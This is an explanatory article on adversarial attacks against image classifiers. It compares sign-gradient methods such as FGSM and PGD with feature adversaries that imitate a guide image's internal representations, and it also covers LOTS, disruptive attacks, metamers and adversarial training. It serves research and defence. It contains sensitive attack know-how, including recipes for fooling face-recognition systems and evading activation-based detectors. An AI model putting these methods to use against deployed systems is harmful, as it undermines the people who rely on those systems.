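# Feature adversaries: adversarial perturbations that imitate natural data, compared with sign-gradient attacks

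## Adversarial examples, sign-gradient attacks and the data manifold

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that an attacker has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong while a person sees no relevant difference. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, labelled correctly, and added a faint pattern computed for each one. The photographs looked almost unchanged, but AlexNet labelled every altered example in the paper's figure an ostrich.

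Researchers still disagree about why such small changes work. A network learns from natural images (photographs of real things), which make up a tiny share of the images a grid of pixels could show. One possible explanation is that the added pattern moves a photograph into a region that contains no natural images. The network has had no training there, so errors would be unsurprising.

If adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, a defender could detect them by how they differ from natural images, and an attack that imitated natural images should fail. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015) built an attack that imitates natural images in at least one respect. It changes one photograph imperceptibly until the network's internal activity closely resembles the activity produced by a different photograph. They called the results feature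 adversaries. If the imitation is good enough, inspecting this internal activity will not reveal the attack, and anything unusual about the image must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the pixels. The better-known sign-gradient attacks are a useful comparison because they are not designed to imitate natural images.

### Classifiers, gradients and pixel budgets

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. That is the format of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Images from ImageNet, a much larger collection, commonly enter a network as 150,528 numbers. (Papers often say "pixel" for each single value, and the same loose usage applies here.)

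A neural network processes the list in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and passes them through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The vector of activations at layer *k*, written $\phi_k(x)$ for an image $x$, is the image's representation at that layer. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network converts the scores into probabilities.

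The loss $L(x, y)$ measures the network's error on an image $x$ and is large when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with each pixel. This is the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, which has one entry per pixel value. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes it in a single backward pass through the network.

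Several norms measure the size of a perturbation $\eta$. The l2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the limit on it is the pixel budget, ε. Papers give ε either in brightness levels from 0 to 255 or on a scale from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8 on the first scale equals 8/255, about 0.031, on the second.

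A perturbation can be small in l-infinity but large in l2. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image move by 8/255, the l2 length of the change is about 1.74. RobustBench, the main public ranking of attack-resistant classifiers, has a separate CIFAR-10 track for each norm. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the limits as 8/255 for l-infinity and 0.5 for l2, so a perturbation allowed on the first track can be more than three times the limit on the second. Neither norm measures visibility directly. Sabour and colleagues use l-infinity and prefer it to l2, but concede that it is not the best available measure of what people can discriminate.

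### The linear argument and the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, began with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The score is $w^\top x$, and a perturbation $\eta$ changes it by $w^\top \eta$. If no pixel may change by more than ε, each term $w_i \eta_i$ is largest when $\eta_i$ has size ε and the same sign as $w_i$, so the perturbation that raises the score most is $\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. With $n$ pixels and an average weight of magnitude $m$, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even when ε is fixed.

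In a linear model that scores a 10,000-pixel image using weights of +0.01 or −0.01, a perturbation might change each pixel by 0.03. If every change has the sign of its weight, the score rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3. If the signs are random, the contributions of ±0.0003 mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about √10,000 × 0.0003 = 0.03. Both perturbations would look like similar faint noise, but the first has about a hundred times the effect. In a two-class model that converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic curve, raising the score from −1.5 to +1.5 raises the probability of a class from 18% to 82%, while a shift of 0.03 barely changes it.

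A deep network is not linear, but over a short enough distance its loss is nearly so:

$$L(x+\eta,\,y) \approx L(x,y) + \eta^\top \nabla_x L(x,y).$$

The gradient now plays the part that the weights played before, and the same reasoning yields the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method needs one gradient and no search. For logistic regression, the two-class linear model, it is exact, meaning no other perturbation within the budget raises the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. A change that large would be obvious in a photograph, but near-binary digits stay easy to read. At the same budget, a deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits,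 with an average confidence of 97.6%. On ImageNet, a budget of 0.007 changed a network's label for a photograph.

Random noise is a good check on the argument, because even large amounts of it should have little effect. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 (on a 0-to-1 scale) to handwritten digits, the digits became hardly readable, but a small network still classified 51% of them correctly. The same network misclassified every adversarial example with a distortion of about 0.06. Training on random noise also gave little protection against FGSM. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, FGSM still produced an error rate of 86.2%.

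Some details of how networks behave nonetheless don't fit the linear explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning their input space divides into regions and the output is an exactly linear function of the pixels within each region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested whether an image and its FGSM version share a region. They did not, and the FGSM direction crossed markedly more regions than random directions did. The paper treats this as refuting the explanation's basic assumption.

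This refutes the strict version of the linearity explanation. But the number of boundaries on a line does not measure how sharply the slope changes at each one, and Goodfellow and colleagues' plots of class scores along an FGSM direction show long, nearly straight stretches. FGSM only needs the gradient at the starting point to remain a fair guide across the perturbation budget, and whether it does depends on the budget's size. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) found that successful perturbations correlated less with the initial gradient as the budget grew, and that some even pointed against it. Linearity explains why an attack that takes so little compute works so well, but it probably does not account for all adversarial examples.

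### What the sign keeps and what it discards

Taking the sign of the gradient discards its magnitudes, which has practical advantages. Every pixel with a nonzero gradient changes by the full amount allowed, and the step stays the same size even when the network's gradients are tiny, as they often are when it is very confident. Mądry and colleagues say they use signs in their own attack because this makes the step size easier to choose.

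A sign-gradient step moves a pixel with almost no influence on the loss as far as the most influential one. This uses no extra budget under an l-infinity limit, because the norm depends only on the largest change. Under an l2 limit it wastes budget, and the best small step is proportional to the gradient itself. If the entries of the gradient followed a bell curve, the cosine between the gradient and its sign vector would be about 0.8. It would be much lower if a few entries were large and many were small.

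The formula also has no term for the structure of natural images. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, and edges and textures have characteristic statistics, but FGSM changes each pixel based only on the sign of its own gradient. It therefore does not control whether the attacked image stays close to natural data. In the experiment with 3s and 7s, the optimal perturbation had no recognisable relation to the shape of either digit.

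### Iterated attacks and the optimised label attack

One large step relies on a gradient that may be out of date by the end of it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each. This is the basic iterative method (BIM):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

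Here α is the step size and Π is a projection that returns the image to the nearest point within the budget. For l-infinity, this means clipping each pixel separately. Suppose a pixel starts at 100, the budget is 8 brightness levels and each step is 2. After four upward steps, the pixel is at 108. A fifth upward step would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If the sign of its gradient has changed by then, the fifth step moves the pixel down to 106 instead. FGSM can't make this correction because it takes only one step. A second clip keeps all values within the valid range for an image. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one brightness level, which meant 20 iterations at ε = 16.

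The standard form of projected gradient descent (PGD), popularized by Mądry and colleagues, uses the same update but starts from a random point within the budget. The widely used software library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) implements BIM as l-infinity PGD without the random start. Because the start is random, the attack can be repeated from different points. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on single images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they acknowledged that an isolated point with much higher loss could still exist.

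Iterating an attack changes the kind of perturbation it produces as well as its success rate. Against an ImageNet classifier, Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM halved accuracy at even the smallest budgets, but increasing the budget had almost no further effect until ε reached 32. Accuracy then fell towards zero, but by ε = 128 people could no longer recognise the images. The iterated attacks found finer patterns that left the picture intact. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports FGSM error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet for budgets from 2 to 32. An iterated version that pushed each image towards the class the network rated least likely had an error rate above 99%.

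The attack with which Szegedy and colleagues had started the field works differently. It fixes a wrong label $\ell$ and looks for the smallest perturbation that produces it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) sets out the two stages clearly. The problem one would like to solve is to minimise the l2 distance from the original, on condition that the classifier outputs $\ell$ and every pixel stays in its valid range. Because that condition is hard to handle, the attack moves it into the objective and minimises

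$$c\,\lVert\eta\rVert_2 + L(x+\eta,\,\ell)$$

over valid images. The constant $c$ sets the price of distortion. If it is too high the label does not change, and if it is too low the perturbation is larger than it need be, so the attacker repeats the optimisation for different values and keeps the smallest perturbation that succeeds. The optimiser is L-BFGS, a general-purpose method that estimates curvature from successive gradients. On 64 AlexNet examples the average distortion was 0.0065, or under two brightness levels out of 255.

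This optimisation is far slower than FGSM, but it uses the magnitudes of the gradient and distorts the image only where that helps the attack. It is also easy to adapt because, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes, an attack posed as a general optimisation problem can include further criteria. Szegedy and colleagues' version produces label adversaries, which are images optimised only to receive a wrong label. If the objective is instead to minimise the distance between the image's representation and that of a chosen guide image, the same method produces feature adversaries.

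### Adversarial training

The main defence uses the attacks themselves. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on a loss that gave equal weight to clean images and to FGSM versions of them, computed afresh as the weights changed. Its error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues stated the general aim as a contest between two optimisations:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\eta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\eta,\,y)\Big].$$

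The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training of the weights θ on the examples the attack produces. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum.

FGSM is a risky substitute for PGD in adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger perturbation budgets, networks trained against FGSM overfitted to its narrow range of perturbations and had no resistance to PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports a case in which accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the training data, while the network still resisted FGSM. Resistance to one sign-gradient attack therefore does not imply resistance to iterated versions of it. Even when training succeeds, stronger attacks cause more errors. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 87.3% accurate on clean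 images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

Pan still describes adversarial training as the most reliable defence known, and its results have improved a lot since 2017. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey of RobustBench correctly classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of images under a standard battery of attacks with a pixel budget of 8/255. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images, so the robust model loses some accuracy. Robustness may also have a limit. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites experiments in which robustness rose with the size of the model and the dataset but levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images fool people too. Those images don't meet the definition of an adversarial example, because a person sees a relevant difference even though the perturbation stays within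 its pixel budget.

### The data manifold

The claim that adversarial examples are unlike natural images usually comes with a geometric picture. Each CIFAR-10 image is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural images lie on or near a much lower-dimensional set in that space, called the data manifold, roughly as the places on a landscape lie on a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space. The manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a point can move while staying on it.

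Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, call the manifold hypothesis controversial and repeat two observations in its favour. First, every natural image has other natural images close to it, which one can reach by changing the contrast or brightness. Second, pixels drawn at random almost never form a meaningful picture. The second observation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows only that natural images are rare, and a rare set can still have many dimensions.

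*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that the images of a single CIFAR-10 class have about 20 intrinsic dimensions, out of 3,072. The method compares each image's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which tend to be more alike in higher dimensions. It underestimates when samples are limited, so 20 is a lower bound. A cruder measure, which counts the main directions of variation, gives about 10. Pope and colleagues estimate 13 to 26 dimensions for the whole of CIFAR-10, depending on how many neighbours they use.

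If these numbers are roughly right, a small change in pixel space can very easily leave the manifold. A smooth 20-dimensional set has no volume in a 3,072-dimensional space. On average, a small step in a random direction has only 20/3,072 of its squared length, or about 0.65%, along the set, and the rest points away from it. Strictly speaking, then, harmless camera noise also leaves the manifold, and classifiers mostly cope with it. For the off-manifold explanation to account for adversarial examples, adversarial perturbations would have to lead further from the manifold than harmless changes of the same size, or in a more damaging direction.

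Authors also disagree about what "manifold" refers to. Szegedy and colleagues wrote of "the manifold represented by the network" and placed adversarial examples inside it, in pockets of low probability. Goodfellow and colleagues meant the data, and held that networks classify correctly only on a thin manifold around the training examples. Salvatore and colleagues define a third object, the set of all inputs to which a network assigns a given class with more than 90% confidence. An image can lie well inside this set without resembling a photograph. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they put the set's dimension at about 3,060 by the cruder measure.

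A claim that an image is "off-manifold" therefore needs to specify the space. A layer with fewer activations than the image has pixels must map some different images to nearly the same representation. An image with an unnatural pixel pattern can have a representation in the middle of those that natural images produce, making it off-manifold in pixel space but on-manifold in representation space.

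A claim that an adversarial example lies on or off the data manifold also needs a stated test, because nobody has an equation for the manifold of natural images in pixel space or representation space. Researchers can only compare a new point with a finite sample of natural images. Sabour and colleagues, for example, fit a local model to the representations of natural images near the guide image and test whether the adversary's representation is as probable under that model as those of other neighbours. A point that passes is an inlier only for that test, layer and reference sample, and a more sensitive test might still separate it from its neighbours. The network's confidence is not a suitable test. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave a digit classifier 10,000 images of random noise, it assigned some digit a probability above one half for 98% of them.

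## What a feature adversary is and how it is computed

A feature adversary is made from two natural images, a source and a guide. The attacker changes the source so that the network's representation of it matches that of the guide. In one example from Sabour and colleagues, the source is a photograph of a car and the guide is a photograph of a dog named Max. The altered image still looks like the car, but it produces almost the same network activations as the photograph of Max.

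This definition does not mention a class label. A label adversary succeeds as soon as the network gives the wrong answer, whatever its inner layers are doing. A feature adversary has to bring thousands of activations close to particular values, and a wrong label is only a likely by-product. As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* points out, the attacker therefore supplies an image and a layer in place of a target label. (Some papers use other names for the method. It is "AMDR" in that review, after the initials of the original title, and the "deep features attack" in *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019).)

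### The optimisation problem

For a source $x_s$, a guide $x_g$ and a layer $k$, the attack looks for

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = \arg\min_x \;\lVert \phi_k(x)-\phi_k(x_g)\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x-x_s\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

The first part is the squared Euclidean distance between two lists of activations, so it measures closeness to the guide only inside the network. The second is the pixel budget, which limits how far the image can move from the source only in its pixels.

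To compute the attack, one runs the guide through the network once and stores its activations at layer $k$. The guide's pixels play no further part. One then runs the current image through the network, measures the distance to the stored activations, and uses backpropagation to find how that distance changes with each pixel. The result is

$$2\,J(x)^\top\big(\phi_k(x)-\phi_k(x_g)\big),$$

where the Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of every activation with respect to every pixel. In the network that Sabour and colleagues studied most, this matrix would have over 600 million entries for the layer they usually attacked, but backpropagation delivers the product without writing the matrix out. Each activation influences the gradient in proportion to its remaining gap, so activations that already match the guide's drop out.

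An optimiser then updates all the pixels, and the cycle repeats. Sabour and colleagues used L-BFGS-B, a version of L-BFGS that allows a lower and an upper limit for each variable. The pixel budget sets these limits, which form a box around the source, so the method is called "box-constrained". Within the box, pixels can change by different amounts, and a pixel can stay the same if changing it does not help.

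### Choosing the guide, the layer and the budget

Almost any natural image can serve as the guide. Sabour and colleagues chose theirs at random from the ImageNet training images that the network labelled correctly, and the method worked whatever the guide's class. The attack never uses the guide's label, so the guide could also show something the network has no class for.

The choice of layer determines how much of the guide the image has to match. Each layer in an ordinary feedforward network depends only on the one before it, so an exact match at one layer forces a match at every later layer, including the final scores, but earlier layers can still differ. Sabour and colleagues illustrated this by reconstructing pictures from an attacked image's activations. Reconstructions from low layers resembled the source and those from high layers resembled the guide, with the change usually starting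 at the layer under attack. When they attacked the third convolutional layer, which is fairly low, the reconstruction from that layer mixed the two pictures.

A low layer also retains more of the picture, which makes the match harder. Sabour and colleagues used a fixed budget of 10 brightness levels out of 255 for most layers and networks, and raised it only for layers near the input. They report negligible visible distortion at 10. Larger budgets made the noise visible, but with photographs they found no case where a viewer could make out the guide in the noise.

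### A worked example with linear features

A linear layer shows why a small budget can be enough. Suppose the layer computes $k$ features of an image with $d$ pixels, each on the 0-to-1 scale. Every feature is a weighted sum of the pixels, so $\phi(x) = Wx$, and the rows of $W$ are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. Let $r = W(x_g - x_s)$ be the list of gaps between the guide's features and the source's. A perturbation $\eta$ produces an exact match if

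$$W\eta = r.$$

When there are fewer features than pixels, this equation has infinitely many solutions. The shortest is $\eta = W^\top r$, and because the rows are orthonormal it has the same length as $r$. If a typical gap is 0.25, that length is $0.25\sqrt{k}$. Spread over $d$ pixels, it comes to an average change (strictly, a root mean square) of

$$0.25\,\sqrt{k/d}.$$

For 100 features and 10,000 pixels, the gap vector has length 2.5 and the average change per pixel is 0.025, or about 6 levels out of 255. The pixel budget limits the largest change, which is above this average. If the features point in random directions, an optimiser that evens out the changes can still reach an exact match with a budget of about 8 levels.

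Setting $k = 1$ gives a rough estimate for a label attack, which can succeed by shifting only the difference between two class scores. The average change is then 0.0025, less than one brightness level. Matching 100 features requires an average change ten times as large, 0.025, which can still be hard to see. With as many features as pixels, the only exact match is the guide itself, and the formula gives 0.25, the ordinary difference between the two photographs.

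The assumed gap of 0.25 matters a great deal because the gap can be much larger for some features. One possible feature is the average brightness of the image, rescaled so that its row has length 1. If the guide is brighter than the source by 0.2 on average, the gap in this feature is 0.2 × √10,000 = 20, and closing it means brightening the picture by about 51 levels. An invisible match is therefore possible only if the layer does not measure such coarse properties or gives them little weight.

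In a real network, the matrix $W$ becomes the Jacobian, which changes as the image changes. No formula gives the answer in a single step, so it has to be found by iterative search. The search can stall before it reaches the guide, or the box may contain no exact match. Nonlinear layers can also stretch some directions and compress others, so a given change in the pixels may close a larger or smaller gap than it would with orthonormal features.

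Units that replace negative values with zero also make the optimisation harder. While such a unit is at zero, small changes to the image don't affect it, so its gradient is zero and can't guide the optimiser towards switching it on. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* when matching activations from a random starting image. They worked around it by treating the derivative as always 1 at the layer they were matching.

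### Results on the first networks

Sabour and colleagues mostly attacked CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. They took 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and attacked the layer called FC7 (the last before the class scores) with a budget of 10. After the attack, the network never gave the source's label, and it gave the guide's label in 95% of cases. They repeated the test on AlexNet, GoogLeNet, a VGG network and two versions of AlexNet trained partly or wholly on pictures of scenes. These networks gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

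The objective contained no labels, but ImageNet has about a thousand classes, so agreement this high is not due to chance. The results do not show that CaffeNet was harder to fool than the other networks, because a rate of 95% in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 89% to 98%.

A label cannot show how good the imitation is, so they also measured the distance between the attacked image and the guide, divided by the original distance between source and guide. A ratio of 1 means no progress and a ratio of 0 means an exact match. The average ratios for three CaffeNet layers were:

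| Layer | Activations | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 15 | ε = 20 | ε = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2 (second convolution) | 186,624 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Norm2 (soon after Conv2) | 43,264 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| FC7 (last before the class scores) | 4,096 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

At FC7, a budget of 10 removes 88% of the distance to the guide, and larger budgets reduce it little further. At the two early layers, almost half the distance remains even with a budget of 25. An image that matches its guide at FC7 therefore imitates it closely only from about that layer onwards, so the term "feature adversary" always needs a specified layer.

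The number of activations does not explain the pattern by itself. Norm2 is less than a quarter the size of Conv2, but its ratios are almost the same. The third convolutional layer is larger than Norm2, and the attack gets closer to the guide there. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a layer's size and the distance achieved are not related in a straightforward way.

Conv2 has more activations than the input has pixel values (154,587), so if it were an orthonormal linear map, the best attack would simply shift each pixel towards the guide's. If the two photographs differ by about 0.25 at every pixel, a budget of 20 would then leave a ratio of about 0.7. The measured ratio is 0.50, which suggests that even this early layer amplifies some faint patterns more than it amplifies the coarse differences between photographs.

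A larger experiment at FC7 covered more than 20,000 pairs. With a budget of only 5, the attack brought the ratio below 0.8 in all but 0.1% of them. The pairs combined 20 source images with a large set of guides, so they are good evidence that the choice of guide hardly matters, but weaker evidence for the same claim about sources.

### Where the method failed

Sabour and colleagues also report failures on LeNet, a small early network. The method worked for some handwritten digits and some CIFAR-10 photographs, but for others they had to allow larger perturbations, until traces of the guide became visible.

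The linear example suggests one possible reason, which is that small images have fewer pixels over which to spread the same total change. A handwritten digit in the standard MNIST collection has 784 pixels. Matching 100 features with a typical gap of 0.25 would then take an average change of 0.089, or about 23 levels, compared with 6 for the 10,000-pixel image. *Feature Adversaries Attack in PyTorch*, a worked example for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, attacks MNIST digits with budgets of 35 and 61, which fits this idea. But those values were chosen for demonstration, not to find the smallest budget that works. Sabour and colleagues mention other possible reasons, including the depth of the network, the size of the image region that each unit responds to, and the kind of images involved.

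Sabour and colleagues also found a failure that image size can't explain. They took a CaffeNet trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on Flickr Style, a collection of photographs labelled by visual style. Attacks on the class scores still worked easily, but attacks on FC7 often stopped far from the guide. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning had distorted the general-purpose representation at FC7, so that Euclidean distance there was no longer a useful objective, but they did not test this. The failure shows that the attack depends on the particular representation as well as on the network's architecture, and that an inner layer can be hard to imitate even when the label is easy to change.

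### A test of the linear explanation

If adversarial examples exist because networks are nearly linear, a linear approximation of the network should be enough to produce feature adversaries. Sabour and colleagues tested this by computing the Jacobian once, at the source, and solving

$$\min_x \;\lVert \phi_k(x_s)+J(x_s)(x-x_s)-\phi_k(x_g)\rVert_2^2$$

under the same pixel budget. For a truly linear layer this would be the same problem as the original one, with the same solution. On CaffeNet's FC7, the resulting images never got closer to the guide than 80% of the original distance. The full method, which recomputes the gradient as it goes, reached 12% with a budget of 10.

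Raising the budget did not reliably help the linearised attack either. A larger budget lets the solution move further from the source, where the approximation is worse.

This is good evidence that one linear approximation cannot describe FC7 over the distance needed to produce a feature adversary. It is much weaker evidence against the linear explanation of label adversaries. A label attack succeeds if it moves the class scores far enough in roughly the right direction, and overshooting does no harm. A feature attack has to match 4,096 chosen values, so every error in the approximation adds to the final distance. The full method also relies on gradients, each of which is a linear approximation that holds for a short step. Sabour and colleagues conclude only that the linearity hypothesis "may not explain" feature adversaries. They also found feature adversaries in untrained networks with random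 weights.

### Objective, constraint and step rule

People often contrast feature adversaries with sign-gradient attacks as though these were two settings of one switch. But "feature" describes what an attack tries to achieve, while "sign-gradient" describes how it moves. An attack involves at least three separate choices:

- The objective is the quantity to raise or lower, such as the loss on a label or the distance to a guide's representation.
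- The constraint limits the perturbation, for example through a pixel budget or a limit on l2 length.
- The step rule turns a gradient into a change of the image.

Attacks with an l-infinity limit often use sign steps, as in the definition of PGD in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), but Sabour and colleagues' attack has such a limit and uses no signs.

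Sign steps can also be used with a feature objective. In their supplement, Sabour and colleagues took a single step of size ε using the sign of the gradient of the feature distance. CleverHans, a software library of attacks, offers an iterated version called FastFeatureAdversaries. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) describes feature adversaries as Sabour and colleagues defined them, with L-BFGS as the optimiser, but the library's function works differently. The documentation of CleverHans' *attacks module* says it is similar to the basic iterative method "but applied to the internal representations". By default it takes ten steps of 0.05 within an l-infinity budget of 0.3. On the 0-to-1 scale that budget is about 77 brightness levels, so anyone who wants images that look like the originals has to lower it.

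Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, used projected gradient descent to minimise the distance to a guide's representation, sometimes with an l2 limit on the perturbation and sometimes with none. With ordinary networks, they could consistently get close to the guide's representation while staying near the source, but with adversarially trained networks they could do so only when the limit was far larger than the perturbations used in training.

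| Attack | Objective | Constraint | Step rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Raise the loss on the correct label | l-infinity | One sign step |
| PGD, standard form | Raise the loss on the correct label | l-infinity | Many sign steps, with projection |
| Szegedy and colleagues | Lower the loss on a wrong label | Penalty on l2 length | L-BFGS |
| Sabour and colleagues | Match the guide's representation | l-infinity | L-BFGS-B |
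| CleverHans, FastFeatureAdversaries | Match the guide's representation | l-infinity by default | Many sign steps |
| Engstrom and colleagues | Match the guide's representation | l2 or none | Gradient steps, with projection |

Sabour and colleagues' attack differs from FGSM in its objective, step rule and number of steps, so if one attack looks more natural or transfers better, comparing them alone cannot show which difference is responsible. Comparing FastFeatureAdversaries with the basic iterative method at equal budgets would isolate the effect of the objective, and comparing FastFeatureAdversaries with the L-BFGS-B version would isolate the effect of the step rule.

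The step rule can affect how well the image imitates the guide. The gradient of the feature distance shrinks near a good match, so an optimiser that uses the gradient's size makes smaller adjustments there. A sign step does not shrink with the gradient, so it can overshoot. Sabour and colleagues found that their one-step images fitted less well among the guide's neighbours than the optimised ones.

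### LOTS

Feature adversaries are one kind of feature-space attack, meaning an attack whose objective or constraint involves a network's representations. LOTS (layerwise origin-target synthesis) is closely related. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, wanted a method that needs less computation than L-BFGS and allows a freer choice of target. LOTS reduces the same squared distance, but its target can be any list of activations, whether taken from a guide image, averaged over many images, or chosen arbitrarily.

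LOTS also divides the gradient by its largest entry, so the most influential pixel moves by one brightness level and a pixel with a tenth of that influence moves by a tenth of a level. Unlike a sign step, this keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's entries. LOTS sets no fixed limit on how much each pixel can change, and it stops as soon as the representation is close enough to the target or the network produces the desired output. Rozsa and colleagues gave up after 500 steps because, in their experience, longer runs produced visible changes.

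Rozsa and colleagues tested LOTS on face recognition, where attacks on representations are useful because many systems have no list of classes to attack. These systems store an average representation for each enrolled person and accept a new face if its representation is close enough. The researchers took photographs of twelve people and tried to make each match every one of the 2,622 identities that a network called VGG Face can recognize. The attack reached every target in systems that compared representations, and about 98% of targets when the network's own classifier made the decision. Its changes to the photographs were also less visible in the attacks on systems that compared representations. This difference depends partly on the threshold for a match, which let through one impostor in a thousand in the experiment. A stricter threshold would have made the attack harder.

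The same three authors tested the effect of the target more cleanly in *Adversarial Robustness* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2017), keeping the network, layer and step rule fixed. They attacked eight photographs against Openmax, a defence that replaces a network's final layer and can reject an image as unknown. Openmax compares an image's activations just before the final probabilities with the average activations for each class. When the target was an artificial vector with a high score for the desired class and low scores for all others, between 64.5% and 91.0% of attempts succeeded, depending on the photograph. When the target was the desired class's average activations, which are a typical representation of that class, between 97.2% and 100% succeeded.

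### Feature-disruptive attacks

Some feature-space attacks push a representation away from the source without aiming for a particular target. One example is the Feature Disruptive Attack, which Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu (2019) introduced in *FDA*. At each selected layer, it weakens activations that are above average for the clean image and strengthens those below average, while keeping the change to each pixel within a limit. It uses no guide image, which Ganeshan and colleagues name as a main difference from Sabour and colleagues' method.

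They were responding to a weakness of label attacks, which can change the label while leaving much of the information about the source image intact. When they reconstructed an image from a network's activations after a PGD attack on the label, the result looked very much like the clean image. They then compared representations just before the class scores, giving every attack a budget of 8 and ten steps. On ResNet-152, the average cosine distance between the clean and attacked representations was 0.81 for their attack and 0.37 to 0.60 for three versions of PGD. The gap was much smaller on Inception-V3, with 0.55 for their attack and 0.41 to 0.51 for PGD.

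A simpler version of the idea is common in recent work on vision-language models. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) uses sign steps to increase the distance between the representations of the perturbed and clean images, with budgets from 1 to 8. The attack starts from random noise within the budget because the distance and its gradient are both zero at the clean image.

Displacing a representation can cause errors even in a system without a classifier. Some geolocation systems estimate where a photograph was taken by retrieving stored photographs with similar representations. For clean photographs, the nearest matches often show the same landmark, but Niccoli (2026) found in *Defending from GeoLocalization through Adversarial Road Trips* that a perturbation with a budget of 2 was enough to make two such systems retrieve visually unrelated places.

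A disruptive attack can therefore succeed with a representation that no photograph would produce. A detector that inspects activations might flag such a representation.

### Model metamers

Model metamers use nearly the same objective as feature adversaries for a different purpose. In perception research, a metamer is a stimulus that differs physically from another but looks or sounds the same to an observer. Feather and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks. They started with random noise and adjusted it until the network's activations at a chosen layer matched those for a natural image, with no limit on how much any pixel could change. If the network is insensitive to the same differences as people are, people should be able to recognise the resulting image.

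Feather and colleagues tested metamers from ten standard vision networks by asking people to assign each image to one of 16 categories. People's recognition fell from layer to layer and was near chance for the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still classified them as accurately as natural images. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms the result for late layers of single networks, but finds that matching several networks at once can produce natural-looking, recognisable images.

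A feature adversary looks like a photograph and a late-layer metamer looks like noise, although both match the representation of some other photograph. The limit on pixel changes explains only part of this difference. Many very different images share almost the same representation, and the search usually finds one near its starting point. When Engstrom and colleagues removed the limit and started from a photograph, the result for an ordinary network still tended to look nearly identical to that photograph. With an adversarially trained network, the unrestricted search produced images that resembled the guide. Feather and colleagues likewise found that adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise, though they were still harder to recognise than natural images.

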